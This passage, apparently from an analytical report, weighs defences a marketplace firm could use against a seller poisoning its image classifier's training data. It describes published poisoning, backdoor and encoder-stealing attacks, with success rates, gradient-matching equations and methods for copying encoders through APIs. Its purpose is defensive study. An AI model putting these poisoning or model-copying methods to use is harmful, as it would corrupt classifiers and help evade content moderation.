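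Averages also obscure how unevenly firms are protected. A firm that uses the backbone the attacker picked still faces a 90% chance of a successful attack, however varied other firms' choices are. Variety across the population mostly limits how many firms a single set of poisons can harm. Published download and derivative counts suggest that firms' choices of encoders are already more varied than their choices of language models.

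### Are differently named backbones independent?

In the arithmetic, every wrong backbone counts as equally wrong. In practice, two backbones with different names can share training data, or one may have been trained to imitate the other.

Shared data seems to matter most to an attacker who uses many surrogates. In most tests by Zhu and colleagues and by Aghakhani and colleagues, the surrogates and the victims' encoders had trained on the same images. When Aghakhani and colleagues trained the surrogates and the victims' encoders on entirely separate images from the same collection, both polytope attacks succeeded only 20% to 25% of the time. The encoders in that test also had half as many training images, which may account for part of the drop. Sharing data isn't enough for an attacker with a single surrogate, as the 10% success rate on a retrained ResNet-18 shows. Networks trained on the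 same data may share weaknesses that an attacker needs several networks to find.

Many versions of CLIP have overlapping training data. *X-Transfer Attacks* drew its surrogates from CLIP encoders trained on LAION, DataComp, MetaCLIP and other large collections. The paper kept the surrogates separate from the encoders it attacked, but several of these collections come from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, so encoders with different names may have learned from many of the same pictures.

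Some encoders are related because one was trained to imitate another. Xu and colleagues found that *Shadowcast* poisons made on other models still worked on LLaVA-1.5, which they attributed to the general tendency of altered images to fool more than one vision model. But those other models, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2, use image encoders from the EVA family, which were trained to reproduce the features of CLIP, the encoder in LLaVA-1.5. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how the poisons would perform on an encoder with no connection to CLIP.

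Related text encoders also seem to be interchangeable for some attacks. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) uses a surrogate model to choose which training sentences should carry a backdoor trigger. Choices made with BERT, RoBERTa or DistilBERT worked well on victim models that used any of the three. Choices made with an LSTM, an older kind of network, generally worked less well on those victims. RoBERTa has nearly the same design as BERT, and DistilBERT's developers trained it to imitate BERT, so a firm that switches among the three gains little against this attack. The attacker only selects sentences, which probably requires less precise knowledge of the victim than matching features does.

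Variety can lose its benefit when the backbones are related, even if the attacker prepares on only one. Suppose victims are spread equally across five backbones, and poisons succeed 90% of the time on the one the attacker used and 40% of the time on the other four, instead of 10%. The average success rate is then 50%, the same as when half of the victims use the attacker's backbone and the rest use unrelated ones.

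### A secret random choice by one firm

The marketplace firm could also create uncertainty itself by listing five suitable encoders, picking one at random and keeping the choice secret. A seller who prepares for one of the five gets the same 26% as before, and one who prepares for all five still gets 60%. If the firm lets people use the finished classifier, the seller may be able to work out which encoder it picked.

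Drawing a new backbone at each retraining would make that information outdated. But the poisons stay in the training data, so each draw gives them another chance to work. At a 26% chance per draw, and assuming the draws are independent, the probability that at least one of four successive classifiers mislabels the knife is 70% (1 − 0.74⁴). Each success would last only until the next retraining, but that may be long enough to sell the knife.

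No published experiment appears to have tested choosing backbones at random against a poisoner who expects it. The nearest evidence comes from attacks that alter the input to a finished model. Some researchers have proposed "moving target" defences against these attacks, which keep changing the model. *Leveraging Sociological Models for Predictive Analytics* (2012) tested random alternation between two spam filters. Under attack, including an attack designed for the alternating pair, the pair classified 86.8% of emails correctly, compared with 66.1% for a single filter. Without an attack, alternating reduced accuracy from 98.4% to 96.2%.

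Choosing a backbone at random from a short public list looks like a weaker defence. *Moving Target Defense for Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (2019) criticises an earlier defence that picked one of three to six known models for each input, because an attacker might build a single input that fools them all. The paper proposes generating new models locally instead. In *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, Rashid and Such (2023) developed ways for an attacker who starts with minimal knowledge to fingerprint moving target defences.

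These results carry over to poisoning only in part. An attacker who alters inputs can watch the model's answers and try again, whereas the seller must commit to a set of pictures before the firm trains. Because the firm moves last, it can do more than choose a backbone at random. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021) gives an example in which the poisoners are ordinary people who alter their photos with a public tool to avoid being recognised. The company that collects the photos can run the same tool on other pictures and train its encoder to give altered and unaltered photos of a person similar features. The existing attacks worked on a standard encoder but failed on one trained this way. The marketplace firm could copy this approach only if it knew, or could guess, how the seller makes the poisons.

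### Several encoders in one system

Instead of picking one encoder at random, the firm could train a head on each of three and take the majority vote. The seller then has to fool at least two. Suppose again that poisons made for one encoder succeed 90% of the time on that encoder and 10% of the time on each of the others, and that the outcomes are independent. The majority vote mislabels the knife 17% of the time, compared with 37% if the firm had picked one of the three at random.

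If a seller prepares for all three encoders and succeeds 60% of the time on each, the vote makes things slightly worse for the firm, because the chance that at least two heads are wrong is 65%. A majority vote helps the seller whenever the seller is more likely than not to fool each head. Requiring all three heads to agree before a photo counts as "permitted" would cut the seller's chance to 22%, but it would also block more legitimate goods. If the encoders are related, the firm gains less from either rule because their errors tend to coincide.

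Tests of voting come from a different setting. *PoisonedEncoder*, by Liu and colleagues, considers a defender who pretrains several encoders on random subsets of the unlabelled data, trains a classifier on each and takes the majority label. The prediction provably stays the same as long as the pretraining data contains fewer poisons than some bound. That guarantee depends on many of the subsets containing no poison. The marketplace firm's three heads would all train on the same poisoned photos, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them. The firm could give each head a different part of its photos, but each head would then have less to learn from. There seems to be no direct test of voting among public encoders against a poisoner who prepared for all of them.

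A firm can also use extra encoders to screen the data before training, but an unrelated encoder may be poorly suited to this. *Nightshade* reports a test with an alignment model, which scores how well a picture matches its caption. At a setting that wrongly flagged 10% of clean examples, the model caught 89% of crude poisons with mismatched captions but only 47% of the optimised ones, and removing those lowered the attack's success by less than 4 points. The paper attributes this to the alignment model and the image generator having learned different tasks, so that they extract different features. The changes that affect the generator barely alter the alignment model's features, so it still scores the poisoned picture as a good match for its caption.

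The same would hold for the saucepan. An encoder that the poison doesn't affect gives the image the features of a saucepan, which match its correct label, so there is nothing to flag. That encoder would be useful in a vote, because a head trained on its features would probably still recognise the knife, but for screening the firm needs an encoder on which the poison works.

*TraceGuard* reports the most thorough test of a filter against attackers who expect it. The filter relied on a single version of CLIP in these tests. Across 19 attacks not designed to evade it, the filter removed an average of 98.4% of poisons, including every *Shadowcast* poison, and 5.4% of clean examples. Attackers who knew the filter had mixed results. In one attack, altering both pictures and captions cut the share of poisons caught to 1%, but it also cut the attack's success rate without any defence from 87.4% to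 8.07%. In another, alternating between two phrasings of the caption cut the share caught to 12.67% and raised the attack's success rate after filtering from 1.55% to 16.49%.

The firm might do better by comparing each photo's neighbours across encoders. A poisoned saucepan photo would be among knives in the encoder the seller attacked but among saucepans in an unrelated one, and few clean photos should change neighbours that much. A seller who expected this check would have to place the photo among knives in both encoders, where an ordinary neighbour filter could find it, or rely on poisons that surround the knife from further away. No published work appears to have tested the check or the seller's ways around it.

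## Does private pretraining keep the attacker in the dark?

A firm that picks at random from a list of public encoders leaves the seller only a few candidates to prepare for. It could instead use a backbone that no outsider can download. For example, it could pretrain its own encoder from random weights and keep it secret, or privately continue pretraining CLIP on its own photos. It could also pay for a closed model, which customers can fine-tune through a service while the owner keeps the weights.

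| What the attacker wants to know | Secret pretraining from scratch | Private further pretraining of a public checkpoint | Closed model behind a fine-tuning service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Hidden, though many firms would pick a standard design | Known to anyone who identifies the checkpoint | Hidden |
| Backbone weights | Hidden | Hidden, but their starting values are public | Hidden, even from the customer |
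| Pretraining data | Hidden, unless the firm uses public data | Only the firm's additions are certain to be hidden | Mostly hidden |
| Can outsiders use the same backbone? | Only if the firm sells access | Only if the firm sells access | Yes, by becoming customers |

### What the attacker loses

Without the encoder's weights, the seller can't compute the features of the knife photo or of a draft poison. Chen and colleagues' fingerprinting method fails too, because it requires the weights of each candidate encoder. The seller has to use surrogate encoders instead, and poisons made on one surrogate rarely work on an unfamiliar encoder.

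The advantage of knowing the starting weights also seems large when the victim trains the whole network. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, attacked victims with and without the attacker's starting weights. Their method simulates two training steps on a surrogate with weights θ₀,

θ₁ = θ₀ − η∇L(D ∪ P; θ₀)
θ₂ = θ₁ − η∇L(D ∪ P; θ₁),

where L is the training loss, D the clean data, P the poisons and η the learning rate. It then adjusts the poisons so that the network with weights θ₂ is more likely to give the target the wrong label. Poisons made on a single surrogate were too specific to that network's weights. The researchers therefore averaged over 24 surrogates at different stages of training and regularly restarted them from new random weights.

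When the attacker and victim started from the same pretrained network, about 25 poisons among 50,000 CIFAR-10 images succeeded 100% of the time. When victims started from new random weights, 500 poisons succeeded 40% to 90% of the time, depending on the architecture and the classes. The comparison may overstate the value of knowing the weights, because training from scratch changes a network far more than fine-tuning does.

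### Attacks on a closed training service

The published attack closest to one on a private backbone targeted Google's Cloud AutoML, which trains a classifier on a customer's labelled pictures without revealing the architecture or training method. Huang, Geiping and colleagues uploaded CIFAR-10 with poisons they had prepared on a small ResNet. With 0.5% of the images poisoned, the resulting classifiers gave the target image, a bird, the intended wrong label more than 15% of the time.

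*Witches' Brew* (2020) describes a similar test with ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The attack altered 0.1% of the images to make the model mislabel a single target. The intended wrong label ranked first in one of five training runs and in the top five in all of them.

An attacker who knows nothing about the backbone can therefore occasionally succeed. But both attackers knew the victim's entire clean training set. It is also unclear whether the service started from a private pretrained network or from random weights. No published experiment appears to have tested poisons made on public encoders against victims with a privately pretrained encoder of realistic size. The tests on "unseen" weights used encoders that researchers had themselves trained on small images.

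### Secret weights, public data

A firm that pretrains from scratch needs far more pictures than the marketplace's several thousand, and it would probably get most of them from the web or a public dataset. An attacker could then download networks that others had trained on the same data.

*Witches' Brew* shows how useful such networks can be. It poisons images using gradient matching, which Bouaziz and colleagues later used on text. The attacker computed the gradients on public ImageNet networks in under four hours on one graphics card. The victims then trained from random weights on the poisoned ImageNet. The attack succeeded 80% of the time against a ResNet-18, with 0.05% of the images altered and no pixel changed by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Starting from new weights gave the victim little protection when the data and architecture were public.

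Hiding the architecture may help more. On CIFAR-10, poisons made on one ResNet-18 succeeded 45% of the time against new ResNet-18s but only 8% against VGG11, an older design. When the attacker used six surrogates, two from each of three architectures including VGG11, success against VGG11 rose to 35%. An attacker can prepare for standard designs this way, but not for one the firm invented.

Private pretraining also gives the seller a second dataset to poison. The seller can no longer add pictures to CLIP's training data, because OpenAI has finished training it, but could still add them to the data for the firm's own encoder. The practical risk depends on how many images the firm uses for pretraining. The *PoisonedEncoder* attack altered 1% of the pretraining images, which would be an enormous number in a large web collection.

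The attack is harder but still possible if the attacker doesn't have the pretraining images. Zhu and colleagues pretrained 12 surrogates on one half of a set of CIFAR-10 images and the victims' encoders on the other half. They then froze the victims' encoders and trained a head on each. The convex-polytope attack still worked against some victims, including some whose architecture wasn't among the surrogates. It worked better on large networks such as DenseNet121 than on small ones such as MobileNetV2, probably because large networks fit their training images more closely. *Bullseye Polytope* repeats this test and reports a success rate of 20% to 25%.

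Even in these tests, both halves contained tiny pictures of the same ten kinds of object. A firm that pretrained on its own product photos would have data much less like the attacker's, and that case seems to be untested.

### Do separately trained encoders end up alike?

Keeping an encoder secret would protect the firm less if all good encoders computed much the same features. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared way of representing the world.

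Their main measure of agreement between two encoders is the fraction of each picture's k nearest neighbours in feature space that the encoders have in common. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks agreed more with one another than weak models did. If this holds generally, a firm faces a trade-off, because an encoder very different from the public ones is also likely to be poor.

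Critics have narrowed the hypothesis. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out that some similarity scores rise simply because a network has more features, or because researchers compare more layers and report the best match. To correct for this, they shuffled the pairing between the two models' inputs, measured how high the score went by chance, and rescaled the real score to account for it.

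They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between the language model's ability and the pair's agreement fell from 0.86 to 0.45 when agreement was measured by the overall pattern of similarities, but stayed near 0.85 when it was measured by shared neighbours. The models increasingly agreed on which items were neighbours but not on the distances between them.

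*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. When the researchers linked all the items into one network with the shortest possible total length, better models agreed more on which items were linked. Agreement was much weaker when the links also had to have similar lengths.

Distances matter to a poisoner because a feature collision has to bring the poison closer to the target than to the decision boundary. Two encoders can give every picture the same neighbours and still differ on whether a poison meets that condition. However, both critical studies compared vision models with language models, and two vision encoders may well be more alike.

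Poisons that surround the target could survive one kind of difference between encoders. Suppose the private encoder's features are an affine transformation of the public encoder's, ψ(x) = Mφ(x) + v, with a fixed matrix M and a fixed vector v. If the target lies in the poisons' polytope under φ, with weights c₁, …, cₙ, then, because those weights add up to 1,

ψ(t) = c₁ψ(p₁) + … + cₙψ(pₙ).

The target also lies in the polytope under the private encoder, with the same weights, and the attacker doesn't need to know M or v. Such an affine relationship is plausible. Huh and colleagues cite an experiment in which Lenc and Vedaldi joined the early layers of one vision network to the later layers of another through an affine layer, and the combined network still performed well.

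But researchers measure similarity on ordinary pictures, and the attacker needs the relationship between encoders to hold for poisons. A poison contains faint changes that the attacker chose for their effect on one particular encoder. Two networks with the same architecture and training images probably represent natural photos very similarly, yet the bullseye attack lost most of its success when the victim's encoder was a retrained copy of the same design.

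*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang et al., 2025) translated features from one text encoder to another. Its method, vec2vec, needs no texts that both encoders have processed. It trains a translator to produce features that are distributed like the second encoder's, keep the same relationships to one another as the original features, and return roughly to the originals when translated back.

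With a million texts for each encoder, the translated features were closest to the right one of 8,192 texts in 82% to 100% of cases, depending on the pair of encoders, but translation into CLIP's features was right at most 35% of the time. Accuracy was nearly as high with 50,000 texts from one of the encoders, but fell to about 1% with 10,000. Training was unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts.

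A translator from the public encoder's features to the private encoder's would be of limited help to a poisoner. Building one takes tens of thousands of outputs from the private encoder, perhaps from a stolen database, whereas the marketplace's seller sees only labels. Even a good translator works from the public encoder's features, so if a faint change to a picture shifts those features but not the private encoder's, the translator will predict an effect that doesn't occur.

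### Continuing from a public checkpoint

Private further pretraining should hide less, because the seller has the starting weights. How much it hides depends on how far the extra training moves the features. The evidence on this comes mostly from attacks on finished models. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that attacks on a language model's internal representations transferred consistently between models fine-tuned from the same base, many with no loss of success. Those models' features had remained very similar.

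Some image encoders seem to move much further. *VEAttack* (2025) reports that attacks prepared on the encoders of mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL, two large vision-language models, rarely worked on other models. These encoders' features formed separate clusters, which the paper attributes to extensive further training. But the encoders it compares also started from different networks, so the extra training may not be the main reason.

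A firm that chose this option would want to train long enough to change the features substantially, but not so long that the encoder lost what made CLIP useful. It couldn't easily check that it had succeeded, because even if it measured how far the features of ordinary photos had moved, the seller's poisons might behave differently.

### Copying an encoder through its outputs

Some companies sell access to an encoder without releasing its weights. The customer sends a picture and gets back its features, which also lets an attacker train a copy. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *StolenEncoder*, did this by making the copy g match the private encoder f on a set of pictures. For each picture x, they minimised a weighted sum of two distances,

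d(f(x), g(x)) + λ d(f(x), g(x′)),

where x′ is a randomly distorted version of x. The second term reuses f(x) instead of asking the service for the features of x′. This works because a good encoder gives a picture and its distorted version similar features, and it saves the attacker from paying for more queries.

Copying CLIP took 113,000 pictures and about 54 hours on one graphics card. OpenAI had trained the original on 400 million captioned pictures, using 592 graphics cards for 432 hours. Across four tasks, classifiers built on the copy were at least 93% as accurate as those built on the original. Copying an encoder sold by the company Clarifai cost $16, whereas using Clarifai's service to train and test the four classifiers cost $931.60.

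Liu and colleagues also tried to stop the copying by altering the features before returning them. Rounding the features didn't make the copy worse. Two other methods did, but only by making the original model less useful to paying customers. *BESA* (2025) describes a later attack designed for services that alter their outputs.

Text encoders are just as exposed to copying. Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024), in *Can't Hide Behind the API*, copied OpenAI's and Cohere's best commercial text encoders of the time for under $300, using about 8.7 million texts. On a varied set of search tasks, the larger copies scored 46.7 and 47.1, compared with 52.5 and 52.8 for the originals. When the copy of Cohere's encoder processed the search queries and the original processed the documents, the score was 51.9. This combination works only if the copy and the original give ordinary text nearly the same features.

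Attackers can also learn about a private model's architecture. Tamber and colleagues inferred that Cohere's encoder was probably a version of BERT, partly because Cohere had published its tokenizer. *Steal the Patch Size* (2026) shows that queries to a closed vision-language model can reveal how it resizes pictures and cuts them into squares, and that knowing this makes altered pictures developed on other models more effective against it.

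A copied encoder that is good enough for ordinary customers may not be good enough for a poisoner. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) cites a distinction between matching a model's answers on natural inputs and matching them even on inputs designed to fool the model. A poisoner needs a copy that matches on both, but the accuracy and search scores measure only the match on natural inputs. There seems to be no published test of whether poisons made on a copied encoder work against victims that use the original.

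The marketplace firm could avoid most of this risk by never returning features. The seller would then have to learn about the encoder from the classifier's labels, which contain much less information per query.

### Sharing a hidden backbone with the attacker

Customers of a closed fine-tuning service usually choose from a short list of models, and everyone who chooses the same model starts from the same weights. An attacker can therefore become a customer and test poisoned data on the victim's base model, but cannot run attacks that need its gradients.

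For closed models this is partly an inference, because Muhamed and colleagues rehearsed through a service using Kimi-K2.5, an open-weight model, and ran both sides of the attack themselves. But the method doesn't require public weights. Souly and colleagues poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's service, and a copy of a closed model can pick up another copy's preferences when trained on lists of numbers the other generated.

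The attacker still has to guess the victim's data and settings. A service may make the settings easier to guess, because many customers probably keep the defaults. But the service's owner has a chance to notice the attack, which nobody has when the attacker rehearses on a downloaded model. Hundreds of small training runs on nearly identical data would stand out in the service's records. The owner could limit such runs or ask the customer about them, though an attacker could spread them over several accounts.

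### Is a secret backbone a design or a key?

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns how it works. Only the key should need to stay secret, and its users should be able to change it whenever they like. Security engineers have since applied the principle to other systems, because designs tend to leak and are hard to replace. By this reasoning, the firm should choose defences that would still work if the seller had its encoder.

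A supporter of private pretraining could reply that weights are more like a key than a design. The firm could publish its architecture and training method and keep only the weights secret. The weights are millions of numbers that depend partly on random starting values, so nobody could guess them.

The comparison between private weights and a cryptographic key fails in several ways. Poisons made on a similar encoder succeed some of the time, whereas a nearly correct key is normally useless. An attacker can learn more about an encoder from every set of features it returns, but can't learn a good cipher's key by reading more messages. Weights also come largely from data that other people may have, while keys are random.

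The biggest difference is that weights are far more expensive to replace than a key, which a user can regenerate instantly. If its weights leaked, the firm would have to pretrain a new encoder, then retrain every head and recompute every stored feature that depended on the old one. Training CLIP took about 256,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $750,000 at the $2.934 an hour that *Can't Steal?* (2022) gives for renting a newer GPU. The firm might also not discover the leak until long after the seller had used the weights.

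A cheaper way to replace the leaked encoder is to run a new round of private training on the latest public checkpoint. This would defeat poisons that depended on the exact leaked weights, but the new encoder would again have a public starting point.

Secrecy can still be useful if the firm doesn't rely on it. It makes the seller's work slower and less certain without weakening the firm's other defences, such as filtering the training photos and comparing predictions with a head trained on trusted data. A firm that already has a good private encoder has no reason to publish the weights just to follow Kerckhoffs's principle.

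### What private pretraining costs

A firm that doesn't have such an encoder needs data as well as money to train one. A small encoder can be cheap. *Can't Steal?* puts the price of pretraining a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at $58.68. But an encoder trained on so few tiny pictures would be a poor substitute for CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pictures, far more than the marketplace firm has in its own photos.

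Weaker features would cause errors every day, even if no one ever attempted a poisoning attack. If the private encoder raised the classifier's error rate by one percentage point, the firm would mislabel an extra 1,000 photos in every 100,000, including some of banned goods. It would be accepting those errors to make it harder for one seller to get one knife past the classifier. Private further pretraining avoids most of this loss and may even improve accuracy on product photos, but it offers less secrecy.

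A firm that pretrains its own encoder privately would also lose the help of outside researchers. Researchers have spent years attacking CLIP and publishing its weaknesses, so a firm that uses CLIP can read about those weaknesses and test the proposed defences on the same network. With a private encoder, the firm's own staff would have to find any backdoors or unusual errors.

Customers of a closed service depend on its owner for this work. They can't examine the weights, and the owner may replace the model without explaining what has changed. They can still compare the fine-tuned model's answers with the original model's, as Sun and colleagues' audit does, as long as the service still offers the original.
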